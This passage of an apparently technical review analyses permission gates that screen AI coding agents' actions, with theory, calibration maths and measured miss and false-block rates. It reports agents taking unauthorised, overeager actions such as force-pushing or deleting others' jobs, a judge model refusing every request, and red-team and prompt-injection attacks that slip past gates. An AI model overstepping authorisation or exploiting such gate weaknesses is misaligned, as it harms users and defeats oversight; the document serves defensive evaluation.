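More than twenty default block rules cover four kinds of harm: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting outside code or services without good reason, and bypassing review on shared systems. Narrow exceptions allow actions such as installing packages that the project already lists. Users can edit the rules and exceptions and specify which servers and services count as their own. By default, the classifier trusts only the repository the user is working in.

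Consent is harder to define. Under the prompt, everything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. In one incident, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode would block this because the job might have belonged to someone else.

Anthropic later added hard denials, which apply whatever the user has said. For example, the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can also add their own prohibitions. Hard denials mean the classifier doesn't have to interpret consent in the worst cases, but it still has to recognise that a command would leak data.

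Auto mode also checks work that the main agent hands to subagents, which are agents that each take on part of a task. Inside a subagent's session, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so any task would look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task at the handover, when it can still compare the task with the user's words, and can refuse it. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did, in case planted text hijacked it. If the classifier finds a problem, it only attaches a warning, and the main agent still receives the results.

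After an ordinary block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path instead of a way around the block. After repeated blocks, the gate involves the user.

### Codex: a sandbox first, then a reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode selects actions for review mainly by the kind of tool, whereas Codex selects them by whether they would leave the sandbox. For example, a shell command that changes only project files normally goes to the classifier in Claude Code, but Codex runs it inside the sandbox without review.

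According to OpenAI, the reviewer checks the agent's requests to run a command with wider permissions, reach a blocked network address, edit files outside the permitted folders, use an external tool that needs approval, or open a new website in its browser. OpenAI advises users to widen the sandbox in small, specific ways if too many routine requests reach the reviewer.

The reviewer is a Codex agent with a narrower job. It receives the exact request and a condensed transcript, which typically includes the user's messages, the updates the agent under review showed the user, and the relevant tool calls with their results. It doesn't receive that agent's hidden reasoning. It can look things up without changing anything, but it rarely does.

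OpenAI thus gives its reviewer much of what Anthropic leaves out of its classifier's input. Codex's reviewer may be able to see where a job number came from, but it also reads text that an attacker or the agent may have shaped. In its comparison, Anthropic got better results with less input, but it tested only its own classifier on its own cases, so the result may not apply to a reviewer that can investigate.

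If the reviewer refuses, the agent receives the reasons and an instruction to find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. If the reviewer runs out of time, Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. The user can override a denial for one retry of that exact action. The retry still goes to the reviewer, which takes the override into account. It can refuse again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Individuals and companies can customise the policy, and a company's settings take precedence.

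### Google: company rules in plain English

*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in November that Google was offering a preview of a gate for companies' agents. This gate acts earlier in the loop than the others. Google Cloud's *Overview* describes a gateway between the agent's software and its language model. When the model's response contains a tool call, the gateway sends the call, the conversation and the relevant rules to a policy engine, where another language model judges the call. If the call is denied, a message replaces it, so the agent's software never receives the proposed action.

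Each call must pass two tests. It has to match what the user asked for, so an agent that was asked to summarise a calendar can't send an email. It also has to satisfy the company's constraints, which administrators write in plain English for one tool or for all of them. In one of Google's examples, a company bans automatic refunds above $75, and the engine blocks an $89 refund even though the customer requested it. Administrators can switch off the test against the user's request.

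The judge reads these sentences as written, so nobody has to translate them into a formal language. Google Cloud still advises administrators to state exact limits and avoid phrases such as "Try to avoid". Ordinary code seems better suited to a refund limit, since it could enforce $75 exactly every time. The judge is more useful when a rule depends on meaning. Pogorelec describes a finance agent that may send unreleased quarterly results only to company addresses, however urgent the request or senior the requester. Code can check the address, but recognising unreleased results in an email requires some understanding of the text.

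The judge lacks facts such as the date of the earnings release unless someone includes them in the agent's instructions. A Google engineer quoted by Pogorelec says verdicts may vary and recommends first reviewing them in a dry run, in which the engine records its verdicts but blocks nothing. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* also requires agents to receive each model response whole rather than streamed piece by piece, because the engine can't evaluate streamed responses. The document's sample configuration fails closed, blocking actions when the check can't be completed.

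### The designs compared

| Design | What triggers a check | What the checker receives | What decides | What a denial returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | Every tool call | The call, company records and a log of earlier events | Fixed rules | The failed rules and a hint |
| ActGov | Every tool call | A short record of the call and its context | Fixed rules, after a language model fills in some fields | The verdict, which becomes part of the session's history |
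| ActPlane | File, process and network operations | The operation, its labels and the state left by earlier events | Fixed rules in the kernel | The reason, often with a correction |
| Claude Code auto mode | Actions that the allowlist, user rules and project-edit tier don't cover | User's messages, tool calls and some facts about the repository | A language model in two stages | The reason and an instruction to find a safer path |
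| Codex Auto-review | Requests to cross the sandbox's boundary | The request and a condensed transcript with tool results | A separate reviewer agent | The reason and an instruction to find a safer alternative or ask |
| Google's semantic governance policies | Tool calls in a model's unstreamed response | User's prompt, chat history, list of tools, constraints and proposed calls | A language model | The reason or the company's own message |

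## What can a gate guarantee, and what can it not?

Engineers can prove that some gates will never let an agent break a given rule. For cars and aircraft, such proofs rest on equations of motion. For AI agents, they depend on the kind of rule, on whether an action can be delayed, and on whether the gate gets correct answers to questions such as "does this email contain personal data?"

### Rules that a gate can enforce by stopping things

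Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied the simplest kind of gate. It checks a program one step at a time, records each step, and stops the program if the next step would break a rule. It has no information about what the program will do later or what it might have done instead.

Schneider proved that such a gate can enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at a definite point, and nothing afterwards can repair the violation. For example, to enforce the rule "Never send a message after reading a file", the gate only has to remember whether the program has read a file and, if it has, refuse every message.

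The gate can't enforce some other rules because it has to act on a finite record. Suppose the rule is that everyone who asks for a resource eventually gets it. However long someone has waited, they could still get the resource later, so the gate never has a reason to stop the program. Adding a deadline turns this rule into a safety property, but the gate still can't enforce it, because the deadline will pass even if the gate stops the program.

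A gate cannot guarantee confidentiality either, for a different reason. Whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, but the gate observes only one run.

When a gate can't enforce a rule, it can often enforce a stricter one. For example, a gate that blocks all of a program's messages after the program reads a secret file prevents it from leaking the secret by message, but also blocks harmless messages.

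### Holding actions back

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes a more powerful gate, the edit automaton, which can hold actions back, insert new ones, and release the held actions later. The paper also sets two requirements. All of the gate's output must obey the rule, and a run that already obeys the rule must come out with its meaning unchanged. The second requirement, called transparency, rules out a gate that blocks everything.

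In the paper's example, an agent in a market must pay for any apples it takes, either before or after taking them. Suppose the agent takes the apples first. If a gate that can only stop the agent lets it continue, the agent may never pay. If the gate stops the agent, it may ruin an honest purchase. An edit automaton can hold back the "take" action until it sees what the agent does next. If the agent pays, the automaton releases both actions together. Otherwise, it issues a warning and cancels the transaction.

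The same method works for any rule that a computer can check against a finite run. The automaton holds all actions back until the sequence so far obeys the rule, then releases them.

This assumes that the delay changes nothing, but many programs need the result of one action before they can choose the next. Ligatti and colleagues proved that a gate can again enforce only safety properties, even with editing, if it has to release each action before the program proposes another and the program may propose actions in any order. An AI agent is usually in this position, because it reads the result of each tool call before making the next one.

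Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, found a partial way around this. Their agent works inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, and the gate sits at its boundary. The gate can release an effect, refuse it or defer it, and how it defers depends on the type of effect:

- It applies a change to a file to a copy that only the agent can see.
- It can hold a request to an outside party if the agent doesn't need the answer yet. The agent gets a stand-in reply and carries on.
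- It can't defer a request whose answer the agent needs, such as one for a web page, so it must decide before the request goes out.

In one example, an agent follows an online guide to set up a code repository, and the guide tells it to install a script that runs whenever someone saves work to the project's history. Legitimate guides do this too, so there is no good reason to refuse the change yet. The gate defers the change and lets the agent continue. When the script later runs and tries to send out a secret key, the gate refuses the request and discards the script.

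Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted text tries to divert an agent from its task. A strict version, which refused everything its fixed policy couldn't approve, let the agent complete 42.7 per cent of harmless tasks. A version that deferred effects and had a language model rule on them let the agent complete 85.1 per cent, about as many as with no gate. With this version, attacks succeeded 2.7 per cent of the time, compared with 47.0 per cent without a gate. The strict version was no safer. These figures don't show how much of the gain in completed tasks came from deferral and how much from the language model.

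### Payments that nobody can take back

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) considers a gate that must rule on each action before it runs and can't reverse it afterwards. Ray proves that if its queries always return correct answers, the gate can enforce exactly those safety properties whose relevant history its memory can track. Enforcing a property here means blocking every violation and never interfering with a run that obeys the property.

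A gate cannot guarantee the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" without sometimes interfering with runs that obey it. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate has no information about whether a confirmation will follow. If it allows the payment and no confirmation comes, the money is already gone and the agent has broken the rule. If it blocks a payment that would have been confirmed, it has interfered with a run that obeyed the rule. Replacing the payment with a different action is also interference, and replacing it with an equivalent payment is the same as allowing it. Deciding at random does not help either.

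An edit automaton can enforce this rule by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives and then releasing both. This fails if the payment can't be delayed. It also fails if the bank sends the confirmation only after it receives the money, because the gate and the bank would then wait for each other indefinitely.

Designers can often avoid the problem by reversing the order. "No payment without an earlier confirmation" is a safety property. LeanGuard has a rule of this form, which requires a customer to confirm an exchange before the agent carries it out.

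Ray's example is an assistant that handles email and payments. One rule caps how much it may transfer to any one recipient in a day, so the gate has to keep a daily total for each recipient. Another forbids it to send anything after the user revokes its access, so the gate has to store a single yes-or-no value. The gate can enforce both rules exactly. A third rule forbids emailing personal data to anyone who isn't on an approved list. The gate can check the list, but it needs a judge to recognise personal data, and the judge may be wrong.

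### Questions that no program can settle in advance

People who write rules want to know whether a rule set can ever block anything, since one that can't probably contains a mistake. Ray proves that no program can answer this for every rule set if the policy language has at least two counters that rules can raise, lower and test for zero. With these counters, a rule set can imitate any computer program step by step and block an action only if that program halts, and no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program halts.

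The gate can still enforce such rules, because it only has to update the counters as actions arrive, but its designers can no longer check the rules beforehand. Restricting the rule language makes that check possible again. If counters only go up and each rule compares one counter with a fixed number, every value above the largest of those numbers has the same effect, so there is a finite set of cases to search. Daily caps and the rule about revoked access both fit these limits. ActGov's exhaustive check before deployment works for a similar reason.

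Gates that read a script before it runs face the same obstacle. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when the paper appeared. More generally, Pérez-Acle proves that no set of machine-checkable rules can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones. Watching a program run will eventually expose a violation if there is one, but can never prove that the program is safe. A gate can check whether a program stays safe up to a time limit, but in the worst case the check takes about as long as running the program up to that limit.

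These are worst cases. In Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs, the problem came from deliberately awkward programs, not typical ones. A gate also only has to approve the safe programs its users need.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves a similar limit for new tools that an agent acquires during a task. It adds that a gate doesn't have to predict what a tool will do if the gate checks each effect as it happens. This is a good argument for checks inside the operating system, like ActPlane's, when an agent writes and runs its own programs.

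### The trade-off between misses and false blocks

When a rule depends on meaning, the gate relies on a fallible judge, usually a language model. Suppose the judge gives each action a risk score and the gate blocks every action that scores at or above a threshold. A lower threshold reduces the miss rate but increases the false-block rate. The trade-off curve, or ROC curve, gives the lowest possible false-block rate for each miss rate.

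Ray checks the mathematics with an artificial judge. Its scores for harmless actions form a bell curve centred on 0, and its scores for dangerous actions form one centred on 2.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. These are some points on its curve:

| Threshold | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 31% |
| 1.0 | 7% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 7% |
| 2.0 | 31% | 2% |

No gate that uses only these scores can do better than the curve. The best gate ranks each score by the ratio of how often dangerous actions receive it to how often harmless ones do. It blocks the scores with the highest ratios first, then works down until the miss rate is low enough. Any gate that departs from this order blocks a score with a lower ratio while letting through one with a higher ratio, so it blocks more harmless actions to stop the same number of dangerous ones. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma,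 a standard result in statistics.

The lemma also applies to wrappers (extra logic around the judge, such as a special rule for borderline scores). If a wrapper receives only the score, it is another way of choosing which scores to block.

A second judge can help because its score adds information. Suppose two judges each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions and wrongly flag 5 per cent of harmless ones, and the gate blocks any action that either judge flags. Under Ray's bounds, the gate misses between 0 and 10 per cent of dangerous actions and blocks between 5 and 10 per cent of harmless ones. If both judges miss the same dangerous actions, the miss rate stays at 10 per cent.

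More context can help too, if the judge can use it. Ray built 123 pairs of cases with identical actions and instructions. In one case the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from a tool's output, where it had no authority. A judge that reads only the action can't score above 50 per cent at telling the two apart. With the context, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 97 per cent, one with 3 billion scored 56 per cent, and one with half a billion stayed at 50 per cent.

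The curve for a given body of information therefore shows the best that any judge could do with that information, and a real judge may do much worse. This is why Anthropic's classifier could get worse when it received tool results, even though an ideal classifier never would.

### Calibrating a gate to a risk target

A designer who doesn't know the curve can still choose a threshold that keeps the miss rate below a target. Conformal calibration does this with a set of dangerous examples. With 99 examples and a target of 5 per cent, the designer ranks the examples by risk score and sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. If a new dangerous action comes from the same source as the examples, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It gets through only if it takes one of the lowest five, so the chance of a miss is at most 5 per cent.

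This works for any judge, but a poor judge or a shortage of examples means the gate must block more safe actions. With 17 examples, even a threshold at the lowest score leaves a 1 in 18 (5.6 per cent) chance of a miss, so the gate can guarantee a miss rate of 5 per cent only by blocking everything.

Ray ran into this problem with 35 dangerous items from AgentDojo tasks. After Ray set half of them aside for testing, all 23 judges had to block everything to meet a target of missing at most 5 per cent of dangerous items. With a 10 per cent target, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed only 1 per cent of dangerous items but blocked 78 per cent of harmless ones. With a 20 per cent target, it missed about 14 per cent in testing, but the data were too few to rule out a rate as high as 26 per cent.

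Ray also tried four sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 on an easier set of 60 hand-picked tool calls. The table gives the false-block rate for each target.

| Target miss rate | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 100% | 58% | 3% | 4% |
| 20% | 100% | 15% | 3% | 0% |
| 30% | 100% | 9% | 3% | 0% |

The smallest model is close to guessing, so it meets every target by blocking everything. The larger ones do well once the target is loose enough for the number of examples. These are small models by the standards of late 2026. A better judge would lower the false-block rates at the looser targets but wouldn't change the first row, which depends only on the number of examples.

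The strength of a guarantee also depends on which rate the certificate limits. *CORA* (2026), a gate for agents that operate phone apps, limits the share of all proposed actions that are harmful and get through. If only 1 per cent of proposals are harmful, a gate that allows everything meets a 1 per cent limit. Ray's certificate avoids this problem because it limits the share of dangerous actions that the gate allows.

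*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) identifies a similar problem within a single tool call. An average over all the fields in a call can meet the target even when the gate often fails on a rare but important field, such as a payment's recipient. The paper calibrates each kind of field separately.

### Small miss rates over long tasks

An agent may take hundreds of steps, and one miss can be enough to cause harm. Let q be the share of steps that are dangerous, β the miss rate and H the number of steps. If steps are independent, the chance of at least one miss is

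risk = 1 − (1 − qβ)^H

Suppose 1 per cent of steps are dangerous and the gate misses 17 per cent of them, a rate Anthropic has reported for auto mode on real overeager actions. Each step has a 0.17 per cent chance of being a dangerous action that gets through. The chance of at least one getting through is 1 − 0.9983^500, or about 57 per cent, over 500 steps and 8 per cent over 50. Keeping the risk to 5 per cent over 500 steps would require a miss rate of about 1 per cent.

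The 1 per cent rate of dangerous steps is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If 0.1 per cent of steps were dangerous, the risk over 500 steps would fall from 57 to 8 per cent. Without a gate, at least one dangerous action would be almost certain at the 1 per cent rate.

The 57 per cent risk over 500 steps also assumes that the gate's misses are independent, which is probably a poor assumption. Suppose the gate misses every dangerous action in 17 per cent of tasks and none in the rest. The average miss rate is the same, but the risk falls to about 17 per cent. If misses were spread as evenly as possible across tasks, the risk could be as high as 85 per cent.

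*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives a general formula that multiplies the chances of getting through each step, given that nothing has gone wrong so far, so it doesn't assume the steps are independent. The paper also cites evidence that an agent's errors cluster. When GPT-4, an older model, edited code, its edits eventually succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time, but only 57.2 per cent after a failed edit. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", and concludes that long runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong. Both papers are about agents' errors, not gates' misses, but a gate that has misread a situation once could easily misread it again.

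Conformal calibration can cover a whole task without assuming that the steps are independent. The simplest method divides the risk target by the number of steps. For a 5 per cent risk over 500 steps, each step gets a target of 0.01 per cent, and the designer needs at least 9,999 dangerous examples to avoid blocking everything. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids dividing the target, so 19 recorded tasks could be enough, provided they resemble the tasks the agent will face.

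*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) calibrates on whole tasks, which allows each step to depend on earlier ones. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) also calibrates on whole tasks, and uses a running total of the harm so far to decide when to stop the agent. This seems the better approach for long tasks, though collecting enough realistic tasks takes more work than collecting single actions.

The formula also treats the agent's proposals as fixed, but a block can change what the agent does next. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a gate and whose judges have identical trade-off curves. After a block, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Analyzing ungated runs cannot distinguish these systems. In Ray's closed-loop tests, some attacks succeeded only when the gate was present.

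### What the proofs leave out

A proof that a gate enforces its rules doesn't show that they are the right rules. The rule "Never send a message after reading a file" protects the file only if the definition of "send" covers every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some may be buried deep in the system. When Sankar and colleagues tested the LeanGuard gate on customer-service tasks, no tool call that its formal rules forbade ran. Even so, a language model that compared the agents' actions with the full written policy flagged violations in 5.6 per cent of conversations, against 9.7 per cent without the gate. Some of these flags may be mistaken, but the formal rules covered only the part of the policy that a check on tool calls could enforce.

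Labels can also be wrong. A conformal certificate limits misses only among the actions that people have labelled dangerous, so if they overlooked a type of harm, the gate could let all of it through without violating the certificate. Rule-based gates have a similar weakness. For example, LeanGuard's guarantee holds only if the facts it receives match the shop's actual records. Kairos assumes that an agent won't disguise where its data came from. If an agent does, the gate still controls when each effect leaves the virtual machine, but it may release the wrong ones.

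The proofs also don't cover actions that never reach the gate. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program with direct access to a hardware device. In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, a single effect that bypasses the gate voids the main guarantee. Kairos has an advantage here because, like ActPlane, it also covers scripts the agent writes.

Finally, calibrating a judge on ordinary examples doesn't protect against inputs designed to mislead it. Such inputs raised the miss rate for 8 of the 11 judges that Ray tested with them.

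## How many dangerous actions do deployed gates catch, and how many harmless ones do they block?

Anthropic and OpenAI report that their gates miss between 1 and 17 per cent of dangerous actions, depending on the kind of danger. Outside researchers have measured miss rates of 54 to 93 per cent for the same products. Most of the gap comes from which actions each group tested and how it decided that an action was dangerous.

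### Anthropic's tests of auto mode

In March 2026 Anthropic tested auto mode, the gate in Claude Code, on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work. The second was 52 overeager actions from employees' sessions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

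| | False blocks among 10,000 ordinary calls | Misses among 52 overeager actions | Misses among 1,000 artificial leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95 per cent of the first stage's false blocks, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. These actions account for more than half of the final misses on the overeager set.

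The 17 per cent miss rate is based on only 9 misses among 52 overeager actions. If the 52 were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be roughly 9 to 30 per cent. But the set contains only actions that somebody noticed, and the gate might do worse on subtler ones. The false-block rate is much more precise, with an interval of about 0.3 to 0.5 per cent. Anthropic doesn't describe labelling the 10,000 calls separately, so it seems to have counted every block of ordinary traffic as false.

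In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared project. The request didn't cover force-pushing. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

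Auto mode did somewhat better on clearly dangerous commands. It blocked 937 of 1,053, missing 11 per cent, in a study Anthropic published in August mainly to compare it with human reviewers. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts, but pointed to the 11 per cent it misses and asked for more independent confirmation.

### OpenAI's tests of Auto-review

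Trębacz and colleagues measured how often Codex's reviewer wrongly blocked requests to leave the sandbox, using requests that OpenAI's own staff had approved in March 2026. The reviewer approved 99.1 per cent of them and blocked the other 0.9 per cent. They also report that 99.93 per cent of all actions went ahead, which leaves 0.07 per cent blocked. This share is about 13 times smaller because it is taken from all actions, including the many that stayed in the sandbox and needed no review.

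A user's approval is only a rough sign that an action is harmless, since people who are tired of prompts also approve dangerous requests. Some of the 0.9 per cent may therefore have been correct blocks.

Real traffic contained too few dangerous actions to measure how many the reviewer missed, so Trębacz and colleagues used artificial cases. The reviewer denied 90.3 per cent of the overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. It also denied 99.3 per cent of the prompt-injection cases that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. With destructive deletions and data tampering included, that rate drops to 90.2 per cent. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer let most of the extra cases through because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed with it, in which case part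 of the drop comes from cases whose labels are doubtful.

OpenAI's 9.7 per cent miss rate for overeager actions comes from artificial cases and Anthropic's 17 per cent from real ones, so these results don't show that Codex's gate is better than Claude Code's. Anthropic's classifier did better on its artificial set than on real cases, although that set tested a different danger.

### Attacks by outside testers

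Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot in which the company attacked auto mode, partly to learn how to test such gates. Over two weeks, its researchers inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. They shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

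The results on unseen attacks are good evidence that Anthropic did more than fix individual vulnerabilities. However, its announcement gives no false-block rate for the strengthened version, so part of the improvement could come from the gate blocking more actions overall, including harmless ones.

Anthropic also commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. But without a gate, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time, so the test had almost no dangerous actions for the gate to catch. Ten runs of one scenario are also less informative than ten different scenarios, and even 72 independent scenarios without a success would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 4 per cent.

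The same test is more informative about Codex. Attacks on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time when the model had full access and 5.83 per cent of the time when it ran with Auto-review and its sandbox. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.

On 27 August, Willison drew attention to a security researcher's public report of a successful attack on auto mode.

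### AmPermBench: requests that leave room for error

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation of auto mode, used ordinary requests with no attacker. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, covers four chores: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a computer cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files (artifacts). Each chore has 32 requests, which vary in how explicit the instruction is, how precisely it names the target, and whether a mistake would affect a development system or one in live use. One request might name a job to cancel, while another says that some stale jobs "could use attention".

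They ran all 128 requests in isolated containers in April, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, and extracted 253 actions that changed something. A fixed policy listed the targets the agent was allowed to touch in each task. Claude Opus then judged whether each action had touched only listed targets. A person checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44. Reversing the six disputed judgements would change the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

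| | Unauthorised actions | Missed | Authorised actions | Falsely blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier checked them | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skip the classifier | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

The 81.0 per cent figure reflects what a user would experience, while the 70.3 per cent figure measures the classifier alone. They differ because auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without review, and 93 of the 253 actions (36.8 per cent) were such edits. Inspecting edits afterwards works for source code, but in this benchmark some project files directly controlled the jobs and artifacts. The effect was largest for artifact cleanup, where the gate missed 78 of 84 unauthorised actions.

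The classifier also seemed to react more to how risky a command looked than to whether the user had authorised it. On live systems, the overall miss rate fell from 88.1 to 74.7 per cent, but the false-block rate rose from 9.2 to 34.8 per cent. The gate blocked 13 of 40 authorised actions for restarting services.

### Why 81 per cent and 17 per cent can both be right

A miss rate is an average over a particular collection of dangerous actions. Suppose a gate misses 10 per cent of blatantly dangerous actions and 80 per cent of borderline ones. Its overall miss rate is 17 per cent if one dangerous action in ten is borderline, and 80 per cent if all of them are.

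Anthropic collected actions that had seemed wrong to someone during normal work, whereas in AmPermBench permitted and forbidden targets sit side by side and the agent has to tell them apart. Ji and colleagues say their result reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict the 17 per cent. The two results point to the same weakness, since Anthropic's classifier also failed mostly on what the user had agreed to. The 17 per cent is probably the better guide for a programmer who gives specific instructions, but someone who tells an agent to tidy up a shared cluster should expect a result closer to the benchmark's.

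### The benchmark on newer versions

Since April, auto mode's classifier has moved to a newer model, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent versions now start terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan. In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran AmPermBench's requests on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent with a similar gate (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026).

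| | Out-of-scope actions missed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

These figures cover only actions that reached the gates, so the earlier figure to compare with Claude Code's 54 per cent is 70.3 per cent. The 54 per cent is based on 24 actions, and its interval of about 35 to 72 per cent is too wide to show an improvement. None of the three gates blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones, and two blocked authorised ones slightly more often.

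The gates also disagreed with themselves. Given the same 24 out-of-scope actions on three occasions, Claude Code's classifier missed 13, 10 and 16.

Yang and colleagues then checked whether the gates had been given enough information to classify the actions correctly. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, they found that the label depended on a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output, although Ji and colleagues had described their labels as a mechanical application of each request's own limits. For example, a user might ask the agent to remove stale artifacts without saying that it may remove only the user's own. Yang and colleagues added one sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, and resubmitted the recorded actions.

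| | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both error rates fell together, which changing the threshold could not achieve. Much of the benchmark's miss rate therefore measures how well a gate can guess an unstated rule. Even so, Anthropic's classifier should have blocked the agent's actions when the request was vague, because it was prompted to treat whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorised. But a classifier that followed this instruction strictly would also have blocked many of the authorised actions, because the agent had guessed those targets too.

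Stating the limits also changed the agents' behavior. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the extra sentence, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. These sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always complete and correct, unlike many real users' instructions.

Gates still made some errors when the limits were clear. A gate may need the output of an earlier query to confirm who owns job 4812, but Claude Code and Qwen Code don't pass that output to their classifiers. Codex's reviewer rates how well the user authorised an action and how much harm the action could do. In one run, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as low in authorisation and medium in risk, but approved 16 of them, usually because the effect was small or reversible.

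Replacing the judge with a larger model from the same company didn't solve the original problem. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but according to the log, the new model, Claude Opus 5.5, had refused to answer any of the 197 second-stage requests, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

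### Harm that the command doesn't show

A gate can also lack information about what a command will do. The command "make clean" runs whatever instructions a project file lists under the name "clean", which may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. For *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a routine tool secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the safe version is always an error.

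The tests ran auto mode through the official Claude Code program but used other companies' models as both agent and classifier, so the results are better evidence about the design than about Anthropic's own classifier. Auto mode blocked only 3.9 per cent of the safe twins, but 62.7 per cent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. On SABER, a benchmark of 682 tasks with more varied dangers, 14.8 per cent ended in harm. An agent with no gate, running in a different test program, caused harm in 71.6 per cent of the first set of dangerous tasks and 19.7 per cent of the SABER tasks.

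Wu and colleagues' own gate, Caper, first runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace and shows a language model what changed. When they replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper and kept the same models, harm fell to 6.9 per cent on the hidden-tool tasks and 10.0 per cent on SABER. Caper blocked 2.0 per cent of the safe twins.

In a test outside Claude Code, Caper's judge ran without the report of changes. It blocked 61.8 per cent of the twins, compared with 1.0 per cent when it had the report, and also allowed more harm. For this gate, better evidence mattered more than stricter instructions. However, Caper's rehearsal covers only effects inside the copy, and a tool could behave differently on a second run.

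### Why most blocks may be false

If an agent proposed 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, a gate with Anthropic's March error rates would catch about 8 of the dangerous ones. It would also block about 40 (0.4 per cent) of the 9,990 harmless ones, so only about one in six blocked actions would be dangerous.

The first stage alone would catch about 9 of the 10 dangerous actions, but it would also block 849 harmless ones. Adding the second stage prevents about 809 of those false blocks but lets through roughly one more dangerous action. That seems worthwhile for everyday coding, but not if the additional action could delete a company's database.

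The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of proposed actions that are dangerous:

| Dangerous actions per 10,000 | Caught | Missed | False blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |

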